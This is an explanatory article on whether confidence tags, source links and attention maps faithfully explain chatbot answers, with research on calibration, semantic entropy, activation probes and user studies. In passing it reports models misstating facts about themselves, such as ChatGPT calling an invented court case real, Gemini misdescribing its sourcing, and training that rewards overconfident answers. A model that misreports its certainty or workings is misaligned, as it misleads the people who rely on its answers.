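# Confidence tags, source links and attention maps as explanations of language model answers

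## What are these three displays, and when does one count as an explanation?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply to whatever a person types. People use one through a chat window in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so the prose alone gives readers little help in telling them apart. Designers and researchers have therefore tried showing extra information next to the answer, usually a sign of how certain the model is, a link from a claim to a document, or a picture of a quantity inside the model called attention.

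Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and gets the correct answer, 1932. The answer could come with any of these:

- A confidence tag. "Confidence: 85%" appears under the answer. The tag could also be a label ("high confidence"), a hedging phrase ("I believe it was 1932") or a coloured highlight over the date. Readers will probably take it as an answer to "how sure is the model?"
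- A source link. A small marker after "1932" expands into a panel with a web address and a passage about the opening ceremony. The reader's question here is "where can I check this?"
- An attention map. The user's question appears again with its words shaded, "Bridge" and "open" darkest. This looks like an answer to "what did the model look at?"

Real designs mix these displays. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users mock-ups of tags and links for a medical question. One tag was a percentage (85% or 30%), and another was a change of wording, from "reliable sources agree" to "I can't confirm this information". One link opened a panel of excerpts from the cited page. Another design combined a tag with a link, so that tapping the confidence rating opened a note that the rating was based on the quality of the sources.

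A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text. After "The bridge opened in", the year 1932 might have a probability of 0.8 and 1923, the year work on the bridge began, 0.1. Some confidence tags come from these probabilities, and others come from asking the model to rate its own confidence.

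Many chatbots also search the web before answering. The system adds passages from the pages it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The procedure doesn't force the model to use those passages. It may produce "1932" from patterns it learned in training, even if its input includes a passage with that date and the answer links to the source page.

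Attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. When the model processes "open", attention lets it draw on "Bridge" and "Sydney" earlier in the question. Numbers between 0 and 1, called attention weights, set how much it draws on each. An attention map is a picture of those weights.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have one property without the other.

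Suppose the user in the bridge example had instead typed, "My grandfather was born in 1932 and loved the Sydney Harbour Bridge. When did it open?" Suppose also that the model had never learned the date and copied the only year in the message. A display that highlighted "born in 1932" would be faithful, but most people would think it was broken. A link to an encyclopedia article on the bridge would look convincing, and the article would support the answer, but the link would give a false account of where the answer came from. A user who went on to ask about ten more bridges would have been better served by the highlight.

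*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a way to test whether an explanation is faithful without already knowing what the model did. If the explanation is faithful, someone who has read it should be better at guessing what the model does with similar questions. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and then guesses what the model will output when the question changes slightly. In the bridge case, if the grandfather's birth year changes to 1930, an observer who saw the highlight will correctly guess that the model now answers 1930, while one who saw the encyclopedia link will guess 1932.

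This test is attractive because people can run it without first agreeing on what the model's "reasoning" is. It sets a slightly different standard from the definition, since an explanation might improve predictions by revealing something about the model's general habits while misdescribing the computation behind this particular answer. How to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about testing faithfulness, reports that conclusions about whether an explanation is faithful can vary across tasks and models.

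Whether the answer is right is a separate question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a wrong answer together with a faithful explanation of how it got there. Suppose the search finds a web page that misprints the bridge's date as 1923, and the model copies it. A link to that page is both faithful and plausible, but a reader who opens it will find the wrong date confirmed. Now suppose the model produces 1923 from its training, and a separate program then attaches a reliable page that gives the correct date, 1932. That link misrepresents where the answer came from, but a reader who opens it will catch the error.

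Each of these displays can be tested on whether it helps people notice mistakes and on whether it accurately shows what the model did. Passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other. How much the second test matters depends on the use, and someone checking one date doesn't need the display to pass it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's real grounds. They argue that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to what the model did may be the worst kind in that situation.

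In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) uses "explanation" in its standard AI research sense, to mean a statement grounded in the mechanism that produced the output: the training data, the model's parameters and the numbers it computed. Sarkar argues that a model's reply to a request to explain itself doesn't meet this standard, because the model generates that reply by next-token prediction too. If the model has no access to a record of how it produced the earlier answer, it can't base its explanation on one.

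The same argument applies to some confidence tags, since a hedging phrase or a self-rated percentage is also text that the model writes about itself. Sarkar describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT to verify one of the cases, it replied that it "is a real case". However, Sarkar's argument depends heavily on its "if". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that models' self-explanations do help observers predict the models' behaviour, which would be hard to explain if such text contained no information about the model. A self-rating could also be informative, but finding out requires measuring it.

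Sarkar is more generous to links, and calls references to web sources "true explanations" because they rest on an authority outside the model. That seems right as an account of why a reader should believe the claim, but it goes too far as an account of why the model made it, as the bridge example shows. A link is evidence about the world, and it explains the answer only when the page also influenced the model.

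A confidence tag isn't really an explanation either. Even a perfectly calibrated 85% doesn't explain why the model wrote 1932 instead of 1923. The attention map has the best formal claim to be an explanation, because its numbers come from the model's computation. But those numbers may still fail to account for the output, and researchers have argued about this for years. By default, none of the three is an explanation in the strict sense, though each may be useful.

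Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* that an explanation must be faithful and complete, and must also take account of what the reader already believes about language. People fill gaps in a partial explanation by drawing on how they would read the sentence themselves. In the question about Sydney, a person would focus on "bridge" and "open", so someone who sees those words shaded on a map may conclude that the model read the question as a person would. Sevastjanova and El-Assady call it rationalisation when a reader accepts a misleading map and so feels informed while holding a false belief about the model. A reader who doubts the same map learns nothing, but is harmed less. A faithful explanation can also fail if it contradicts what the reader expects and the reader explains it away instead of changing their mind.

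### Trust, reliance and the usual experiment

Trust is an attitude toward the model, while reliance is acting on its answers. People often rely more on a model they trust, but a student with ten minutes to a deadline may distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer, while another may trust it and still check everything it says. Overreliance means accepting wrong answers. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so a display that makes people suspicious of every answer doesn't achieve it.

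In the usual experiment, researchers pick questions with known answers and arrange for the model's answer to be wrong on some of them. They randomly assign participants to see the answers with or without a display. Each participant reads a question and the model's answer, then gives their own answer, often with a rating of trust or certainty. In a common variant, participants answer alone first and may revise after seeing the model's answer. This helps distinguish people who followed the model from people who already knew the answer.

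An invented example shows why the score has to include both kinds of mistake. Suppose a model gets fourteen of twenty answers right. Without a confidence tag, a typical participant accepts thirteen of the right answers and five of the six wrong ones. With a tag that shows low confidence for nearly every answer, the participant accepts nine of the right answers and two of the wrong ones. Overreliance falls from five cases to two, but the number of appropriate decisions (right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected) also falls, from fourteen to thirteen.

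The results also depend on the share of wrong answers that the researchers choose. Suppose people accept and reject answers at the same rates as before, but the model is now wrong on only one question in twenty. The participant without a tag makes about eighteen appropriate decisions, and the one with the gloomy tag makes about thirteen. A display that mainly makes people suspicious can therefore look better in an experiment with many planted errors than it would on a chatbot that is usually right.

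Some studies measure only attitudes. In the largest part of their work, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 people, varying the type of tag or source display (including none), the topic (gardening, mathematics or medicine) and whether the chatbot's response was correct. Participants rated how accurate the response seemed, whether it gave enough information, how much they trusted the chatbot and how they felt about it, both before and after learning whether the response was correct. This design can show that a display changes what people think of an answer, but not whether they would act on it.

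### What the main chatbots show at the end of 2026

ChatGPT and Claude routinely provide source links when they search the web. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, selecting a citation opens the source, pointing at one on desktop shows a preview, and a Sources button lists the cited pages together with other relevant links. OpenAI also warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. The Sources button may be hard to find, since Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) reported in August that it was sometimes inside a "More actions" menu. According to Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search*, every Claude response that uses web search includes citations, with source links and, where appropriate, quotations.

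Both versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant show source links. The consumer version puts cited sources in the text and again at the bottom of the response, according to Microsoft's *Bringing the best of AI search to Copilot* (2025). Microsoft tells users of the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, that they have "complete visibility into the sources Copilot referenced". This is a claim about what the system did, which a list of links alone can't establish.

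Google is more careful on this point. *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes the links behind the Sources button as "sources and related content" and notes that some responses have none. Asking Gemini does not resolve this, because it can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources, as Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* acknowledges.

Explicit confidence tags are much rarer. None of these help pages describes a percentage or a "high confidence" label on ordinary answers. The closest thing in a major product was Gemini's double-check button, which Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* still described in October 2024. The button ran a Google search on the finished answer, then coloured a statement green if the search found similar content and orange if it found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Microsoft's design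 guide *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* treats the colours as a visual way of expressing uncertainty, but they were based on the search and did not show the model's own probabilities. Google warned that the link beside a green statement was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". By October 2026 Google's help page on sources no longer described the feature.

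When chatbots signal doubt today, they mostly do it in their wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that publicly available models in early 2024 seldom expressed uncertainty, even when their answers were wrong. Developers now ask models to express it. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, for instance, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to convey no more or less confidence than it has.

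None of the help pages mentions attention maps. This kind of shaded text appears mainly in research papers and in software for people who study models, so most chatbot users have probably never seen it. As a result, there is a good deal of technical work on what the attention weights mean, but much less on what people do when they see the maps.

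## Where does a confidence tag come from, and does it match how often the model is right?

A program could have produced the 85% under the bridge answer in any of four ways. It can calculate the number from the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, or ask the model to rate its own answer. It can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Or it can feed the model's activations (the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text) to a small classifier trained to recognise errors. The four methods often give different numbers for the same answer.

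| Source of the number | What it measures | Cost | Needs the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model was to write these exact tokens | Almost none | Yes, the probabilities |
| Stated confidence | The rating the model writes when asked | A few tokens, or one extra request | No |
| Agreement among samples | How often the model gives an answer with the same meaning | Several extra answers, plus comparisons between them | Not in the simplest version |
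| Classifier on activations | How closely the activations resemble those behind known errors | Little to run, a lot to train | Yes, the activations |

Some displays that look like confidence tags, such as the colours from Gemini's double-check button, measure none of these. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) coloured parts of an answer by a "factuality score", which rates how well the text agrees with a source document.

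### Token probabilities

To shade individual words in answers to medical questions, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used the logarithm of each token's probability, which the model supplied as it wrote. They removed punctuation, averaged the logarithms of the tokens that make up each word, and turned the average into an uncertainty score:

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

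If a model splits a word into three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their logarithms are about −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, with a mean of about −0.34. The exponential of that mean is about 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. Multiplying the three probabilities instead would give 0.36 and an uncertainty of 0.64, which would make long words look doubtful just because they contain more tokens.

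The model already computes these probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Outsiders can use it only if the company that runs the model shares the probabilities, and not all companies do. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, couldn't get them for OpenAI's o3.

A bigger problem is that the model assigns probabilities to particular wordings. It can answer the bridge question with "1932", "It opened in 1932" or "The bridge opened in March 1932". If it spreads its probability over these openings, the first word of the one it picks gets a low score, even though all three give the same year. A reader therefore can't tell from a low score whether the phrasing, the fact or both were uncertain.

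Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this, because a single letter stands for the whole answer. But Michael and colleagues still had trouble with models that write out their reasoning first. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, that sentence biases the probability of "C" on the final line, making it a poor guide to whether C is right.

### Confidence the model states

The second method is to ask the model how confident it is, which works with any chatbot. A variant called P(True) shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true and reads off the probability of the token "true", so it requires access to token probabilities.

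A model's confidence rating depends on how one asks for it. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, had two models rate the same answers again under differently worded but equivalent prompts. The scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across a cut-off of 0.8. The response format can matter far more. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations that called for uncertainty. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it had to pick a number.

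Models also round their figures, as people do, so a tag of 85% is often less precise than it looks. When Michael and colleagues asked models for the probability that a guess was close enough, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%. The share was 61% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

### Agreement among samples

Repeating the question gets around the problem of wording, provided that the program compares meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and sorted them into groups. Two answers went into the same group if each implied the other, which a second language model or a specialised program judged. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. *HalluScan* (2026) gives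 a version that needs only counting, where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose seven of ten answers to the bridge question give 1932 in various wordings, two give 1923 and one gives 1930. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten gave different years. A program that compared exact strings would also get 2.30 for the original ten if no two were worded identically.

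Farquhar and colleagues found that sorting answers by meaning helped separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy, which sorts answers by meaning, reached 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. Most of the models were small ones from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The program can also group answers wrongly. When some answers gave "1 October 1998" and others "1998", it put them in different groups and reported a confident answer as a doubtful one.

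Generating several answers takes several times as much computation as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers make 45 pairs to compare. That paper uses Bayesian statistics to estimate the entropy with less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a classifier to predict the entropy from the activations behind a single answer.

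Reducing the compute needed for sampling doesn't help catch errors that the model makes every time. A model that learned the year 1923 from a misprint may give 1923 in all ten answers, which produces an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is for arbitrary errors and doesn't catch consistent ones. Consistent errors aren't rare. When Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each of 100 trivia questions from two models, all three agreed with the original answer on four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

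### Classifiers on internal activations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained classifiers to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations $h_i$ at token $i$ by a list of learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

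$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Running the classifiers adds almost no computation, and most of the work is in labelling their training data. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and other specifics in thousands of long answers and mark which ones it could find support for. In a check with planted errors, this labelling missed about a fifth of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items, so the classifiers were trained on some incorrect labels.

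The probes still did much better than semantic entropy on long answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose internals are public, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trained small additions to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long text, got 0.71. The best version catches about 70% of the invented items at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones. In an answer with fifty genuine names and dates and five invented ones, it would catch three or four of the invented ones and wrongly flag five genuine ones.

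It is less clear how well such classifiers work on unfamiliar material. Farquhar and colleagues tested an earlier one that got worse on questions unlike its training data. Obeso and colleagues built probes that still worked well on medical answers and even on mathematics, perhaps because the probes were trained on a much wider range of text.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if, among the answers tagged 80%, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

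$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model tags 100 answers 90% and gets 75 right, and tags another 100 answers 60% and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

A model that is right 75% of the time and tags every answer 75% has a calibration error of zero. But the tag doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check, because wrong answers carry the same number as right ones. The model's AUROC is 0.5. The model with the calibration error of 0.075 has an AUROC of about 0.59, so it is worse calibrated but slightly more useful. Telling right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and a confidence tag needs it to help readers find errors.

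Poor calibration is also the easier fault to fix. If 75% of the answers tagged 90% turn out to be right in test after test, a designer can change the tag to 75%. Relabelling can't make the constant tag distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because every answer gets the same tag.

Many studies also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and the constant 75% tag scores 0.1875.

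### How well calibrated are current models?

Language models are overconfident on average. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy depends strongly on difficulty, which the average doesn't show. One test gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers could calculate the true probability from US life tables. For the hardest version, a guess within one year, the models stated 34% on average when the true figure was about 10%. For the easiest, within 20 years, they stated 81% when the true figure was 92%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but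 by too little. Tags are therefore least trustworthy on hard questions, where readers most need them.

Reasoning models did much better on this test than chat models. Their average calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for chat models, and the correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and also found large differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one person who took the test. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning it did. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model,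 which scored 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model isn't the best calibrated. That particular claim is shaky, since the most accurate model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ties for first place to three decimals. The Brier score also rewards being right, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration. The models that lost to random guessing despite reasonable accuracy are better evidence that the two can come apart. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these tests, and the result for Flash-Lite is a reason not to assume that newer ones are better calibrated.

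Part of the overconfidence comes from training. A model first learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that found this second stage harms calibration. It also measures the effect in six recent open models, using the probabilities that each model gave to the options in a multiple-choice test. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.22 in the finished models in their normal chat format, while accuracy improved by about five points. The error rose much less for Llama 3.1 70B (from 0.06 to 0.11) than for the small Gemma 3 4B (from 0.06 to 0.42).

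Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the first stage of training, text prediction, produces calibration because poor calibration makes predictions worse. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time, it could predict text better just by shifting some probability elsewhere, and long training tends to make such easy improvements. They found that base models were well calibrated when they measured confidence by agreement among samples, and that training with reinforcement learning broke this calibration. If an answer is right 60% of the time and no alternative does better, a model earns the highest reward by giving that answer every time. Repeated samples then agree completely, even though the answer is wrong in four cases out of ten.

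Human preferences may add to this, if people rate confident answers more highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models, the programs that score answers in place of human raters during training, favoured confident answers whether or not they were right. Their own figures cover the whole second stage, so we can't tell from them how much of the damage comes from preferences.

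They did find another cause of overconfidence, and it is easy to fix. Models gave an answer a higher confidence rating when the transcript presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. The difference averaged 18 percentage points for stated percentages and 27 for labels such as "high". Putting the answer in the user's message before asking for a rating reduces overconfidence without retraining.

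Researchers haven't settled whether token probabilities or stated confidence measure a model's confidence better. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence worse calibrated than token probabilities in every instruction-tuned model it compared, by 0.29 to 0.58 in expected calibration error, on a hard ten-option test where the models were right less than 30% of the time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. But Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in the three models where they could compare the two. On easy trivia, Meyer and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 from stated confidence, against 0.77 and 0.79 from agreement among samples, though with only nine and eight errors to detect. Stated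 confidence seems to work well on short, easy questions and to fail on hard ones.

### Confidence in single claims

A single confidence score is of little use for a long answer that mixes true and false statements, so claim-level methods first split the answer into claims. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) defines a claim as a single factual assertion that someone could check against evidence and understand without the rest of the answer. "She was born in Leeds in 1950 and became a chemist" would make three claims, one each for her birthplace, birth year and profession.

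Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared many ways to score confidence in the pieces of a long answer. One of the simplest methods matched or nearly matched the best. It uses a language model to extract the claims, generates ten more answers to the same prompt, and scores each claim by averaging how strongly each of the ten implies it. For example, if eight of ten biographies clearly say the person was born in Leeds and two clearly don't, that claim scores about 0.8. A typical answer had about 25 claims, so the method needs about 250 comparisons as well as the ten extra answers, but the gains beyond five extra answers were negligible.

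A more elaborate approach, which Farquhar and colleagues had used for biographies, turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. It did poorly in the comparison, partly because a small claim can produce a question with several correct answers. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but "comedian" and "writer" are also correct, so the model's answers can vary even when none of them is wrong.

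Even the best scores had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and the topic, and their calibration error was rarely below 0.1. The scores are better for ranking claims than as percentages to show readers. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the least confident half of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the accuracy of the rest rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of 100 claims, 72 of them true, this keeps about 45 true claims and 5 false ones, so it deletes more true claims (27) than false ones (23).

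Models can also rate their own claims as they write. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to list its claims with a confidence for each, then compose the answer from the list. Without special training, the ratings may not be very informative. In 100 biography claims that models had tagged with their own confidence, Meyer and colleagues found only a modest difference in confidence between supported and contradicted claims.

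*Position* (2026), whose subtitle calls the field "just unsupervised clustering", argues that agreement can't substitute for truth and that having one language model grade another is circular. It proposes that programs check each claim against search engines, databases or proof checkers. That would probably catch more errors, including errors the model makes consistently, but the resulting tag would measure factuality rather than the model's confidence.

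### Is a well calibrated number a faithful report?

A confidence tag can be well calibrated without reflecting anything inside the model. If a model is right 75% of the time, a constant 75% tag is perfectly calibrated, and a designer could print it without looking at the model's output. Relabelling every 90% tag as 75% can also improve calibration without changing anything inside the model. Researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out whether a tag reflects them.

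In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 27B and two smaller models make up a confidence rating at the moment someone asks for it. They found that the models mostly don't, because information about confidence was present in the activations at the line break right after the answer, before the model gave a rating. When the researchers copied the activations at that position from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence dropped, although the question and answer stayed the same. Token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

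This weakens Sarkar's argument as it applies to confidence tags, because the rating draws on something the model computed around the time of the answer. But the rating may not be a good guide to correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision considerably better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Token probabilities had no consistent bias of this kind and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On this evidence, a stated 90% may be a fairly faithful report of how ready the model is to commit to its answer, but a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is true.

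The same model may contain a better estimate of how often it is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found a pattern in the activations of small open models that tracked how often the model got a question right, with a correlation of 0.80 in one of them. A second pattern, which tracked high stated confidence, was almost unrelated to the first. When the model had to solve a problem and rate itself in the same response, the two patterns pulled in opposite directions. The researchers then used the first pattern to estimate the model's accuracy and adjusted its activations until the stated confidence matched that estimate, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. However, the adjusted number isn't the one the model would have stated by itself.

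Obeso and colleagues trained a probe, a classifier that reads a model's activations, on one model. The probe could flag made-up claims in text written by a different model almost as well, with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Much of what it detects must therefore be recoverable from the text. A company could use such a probe to put good confidence tags on a chatbot's answers, but the tags would be based on the activations of a second model that had no part in writing the answers.

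## What do people take a confidence tag to mean, and does it improve their judgement?

Before readers can use a tag such as "85% confident", they have to decide what the 85% measures. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users in March 2025, four readings came up:

- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- 85% of the answer is right.
- 85% of the answer agrees with the source it cites.
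- The system has already checked the answer. One interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

Each reading calls for a different response. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes twenty claims and carries an 85% tag. Someone with the first reading thinks the answer is probably fine and might check the claim that matters most. Someone with the second expects about three false claims and should look for them. On the third reading, an answer that accurately copies a bad web page would still deserve a high tag, so the reader should find out who wrote the page. Someone with the fourth reading has no reason to check anything.

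If a tag is well calibrated, the first reading is correct, however the program produced the number. The second would fit a tag that averaged the scores of individual claims, and the third fits displays like the factuality colours that Do and colleagues tested. The fourth is wrong for any tag based only on the model's probabilities, self-ratings, repeated answers or activations, because none of those methods involves looking anything up.

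Several interviewees switched between readings during a single conversation. There were eight interviewees, all aged 16 to 29, so the interviews show that these readings exist but not how common they are. The mock-up whose note tied the confidence rating to the quality of the sources may also have suggested the third reading to some of them. One interviewee said the tag could help them decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is a sensible use even if the tag's meaning is somewhat vague.

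### Do tags change what people think of an answer?

People say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In May 2025 Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 79% said knowing this was important for health advice, 59% for everyday needs such as recipes, and 42% for role-play and games. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer, and they more often searched online or looked at the sources. This may be partly because chatbots routinely provide links but rarely provide confidence tags.

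The researchers then ran their experiment with 5,151 people. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds on a screenshot of a single exchange about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a pushed block accelerates, or how much of the blood pressure drug labetalol to take. The answer was either right or badly wrong. One wrong answer gave a starting labetalol dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

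There were six versions of the display:

- no tag or source
- a "high" or "low" confidence label under the answer
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence

High-confidence tags raised ratings of accuracy only slightly, from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Ratings differed by the same amount between right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62), so participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. After correction for the number of comparisons, perceived accuracy did not differ reliably between any two of the six displays, including the one with no tag or source.

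Tags had small effects before participants learned whether the answer was right. Once participants knew, the differences in trust between displays disappeared. This is fairly weak evidence against tags, because someone who already knows that a dose is wrong has no use for an estimate of the chance that it's wrong.

The experiment can't show whether a calibrated tag helps, because the researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. A participant who believed every tag would have become no better at spotting errors. The experiment instead measures how far a tag sways people when it carries no information. Each participant also saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the tags were reliable. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may have been smaller because participants didn't have to make a decision. The study does give a fairly precise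 estimate, from a large and demographically balanced sample, of how little a tag changes first impressions.

They also found that people rated medical answers lower than answers on other topics, whatever the confidence tag. They suggest that the tags had less effect on medical questions, but their analysis doesn't support this, since the effect of high or low confidence on perceived accuracy and trust didn't differ significantly between topics.

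Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which runs its own chatbot, and one of the four now works at OpenAI. Some of the measures, such as willingness to use the chatbot again or recommend it, seem like things a company would want to know. But Meta doesn't obviously benefit from a finding that these displays make little difference.

A tag can also affect people's confidence in their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants rated this confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's stated certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low.

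### What models know and what people think they know

Without a tag, readers have to judge an answer from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They collected answers to multiple-choice exam questions from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and to trivia questions from GPT-4o mini. For each answer, they recorded the confidence implied by the model's token probabilities. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The main experiments had 301 participants, who each judged 40 questions.

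The researchers compared the two sets of estimates on calibration error, where lower is better, and on AUROC, where higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, usual explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
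| **AUROC** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, usual explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers given the usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were right. On the exam questions, readers mostly overestimated the model's accuracy.

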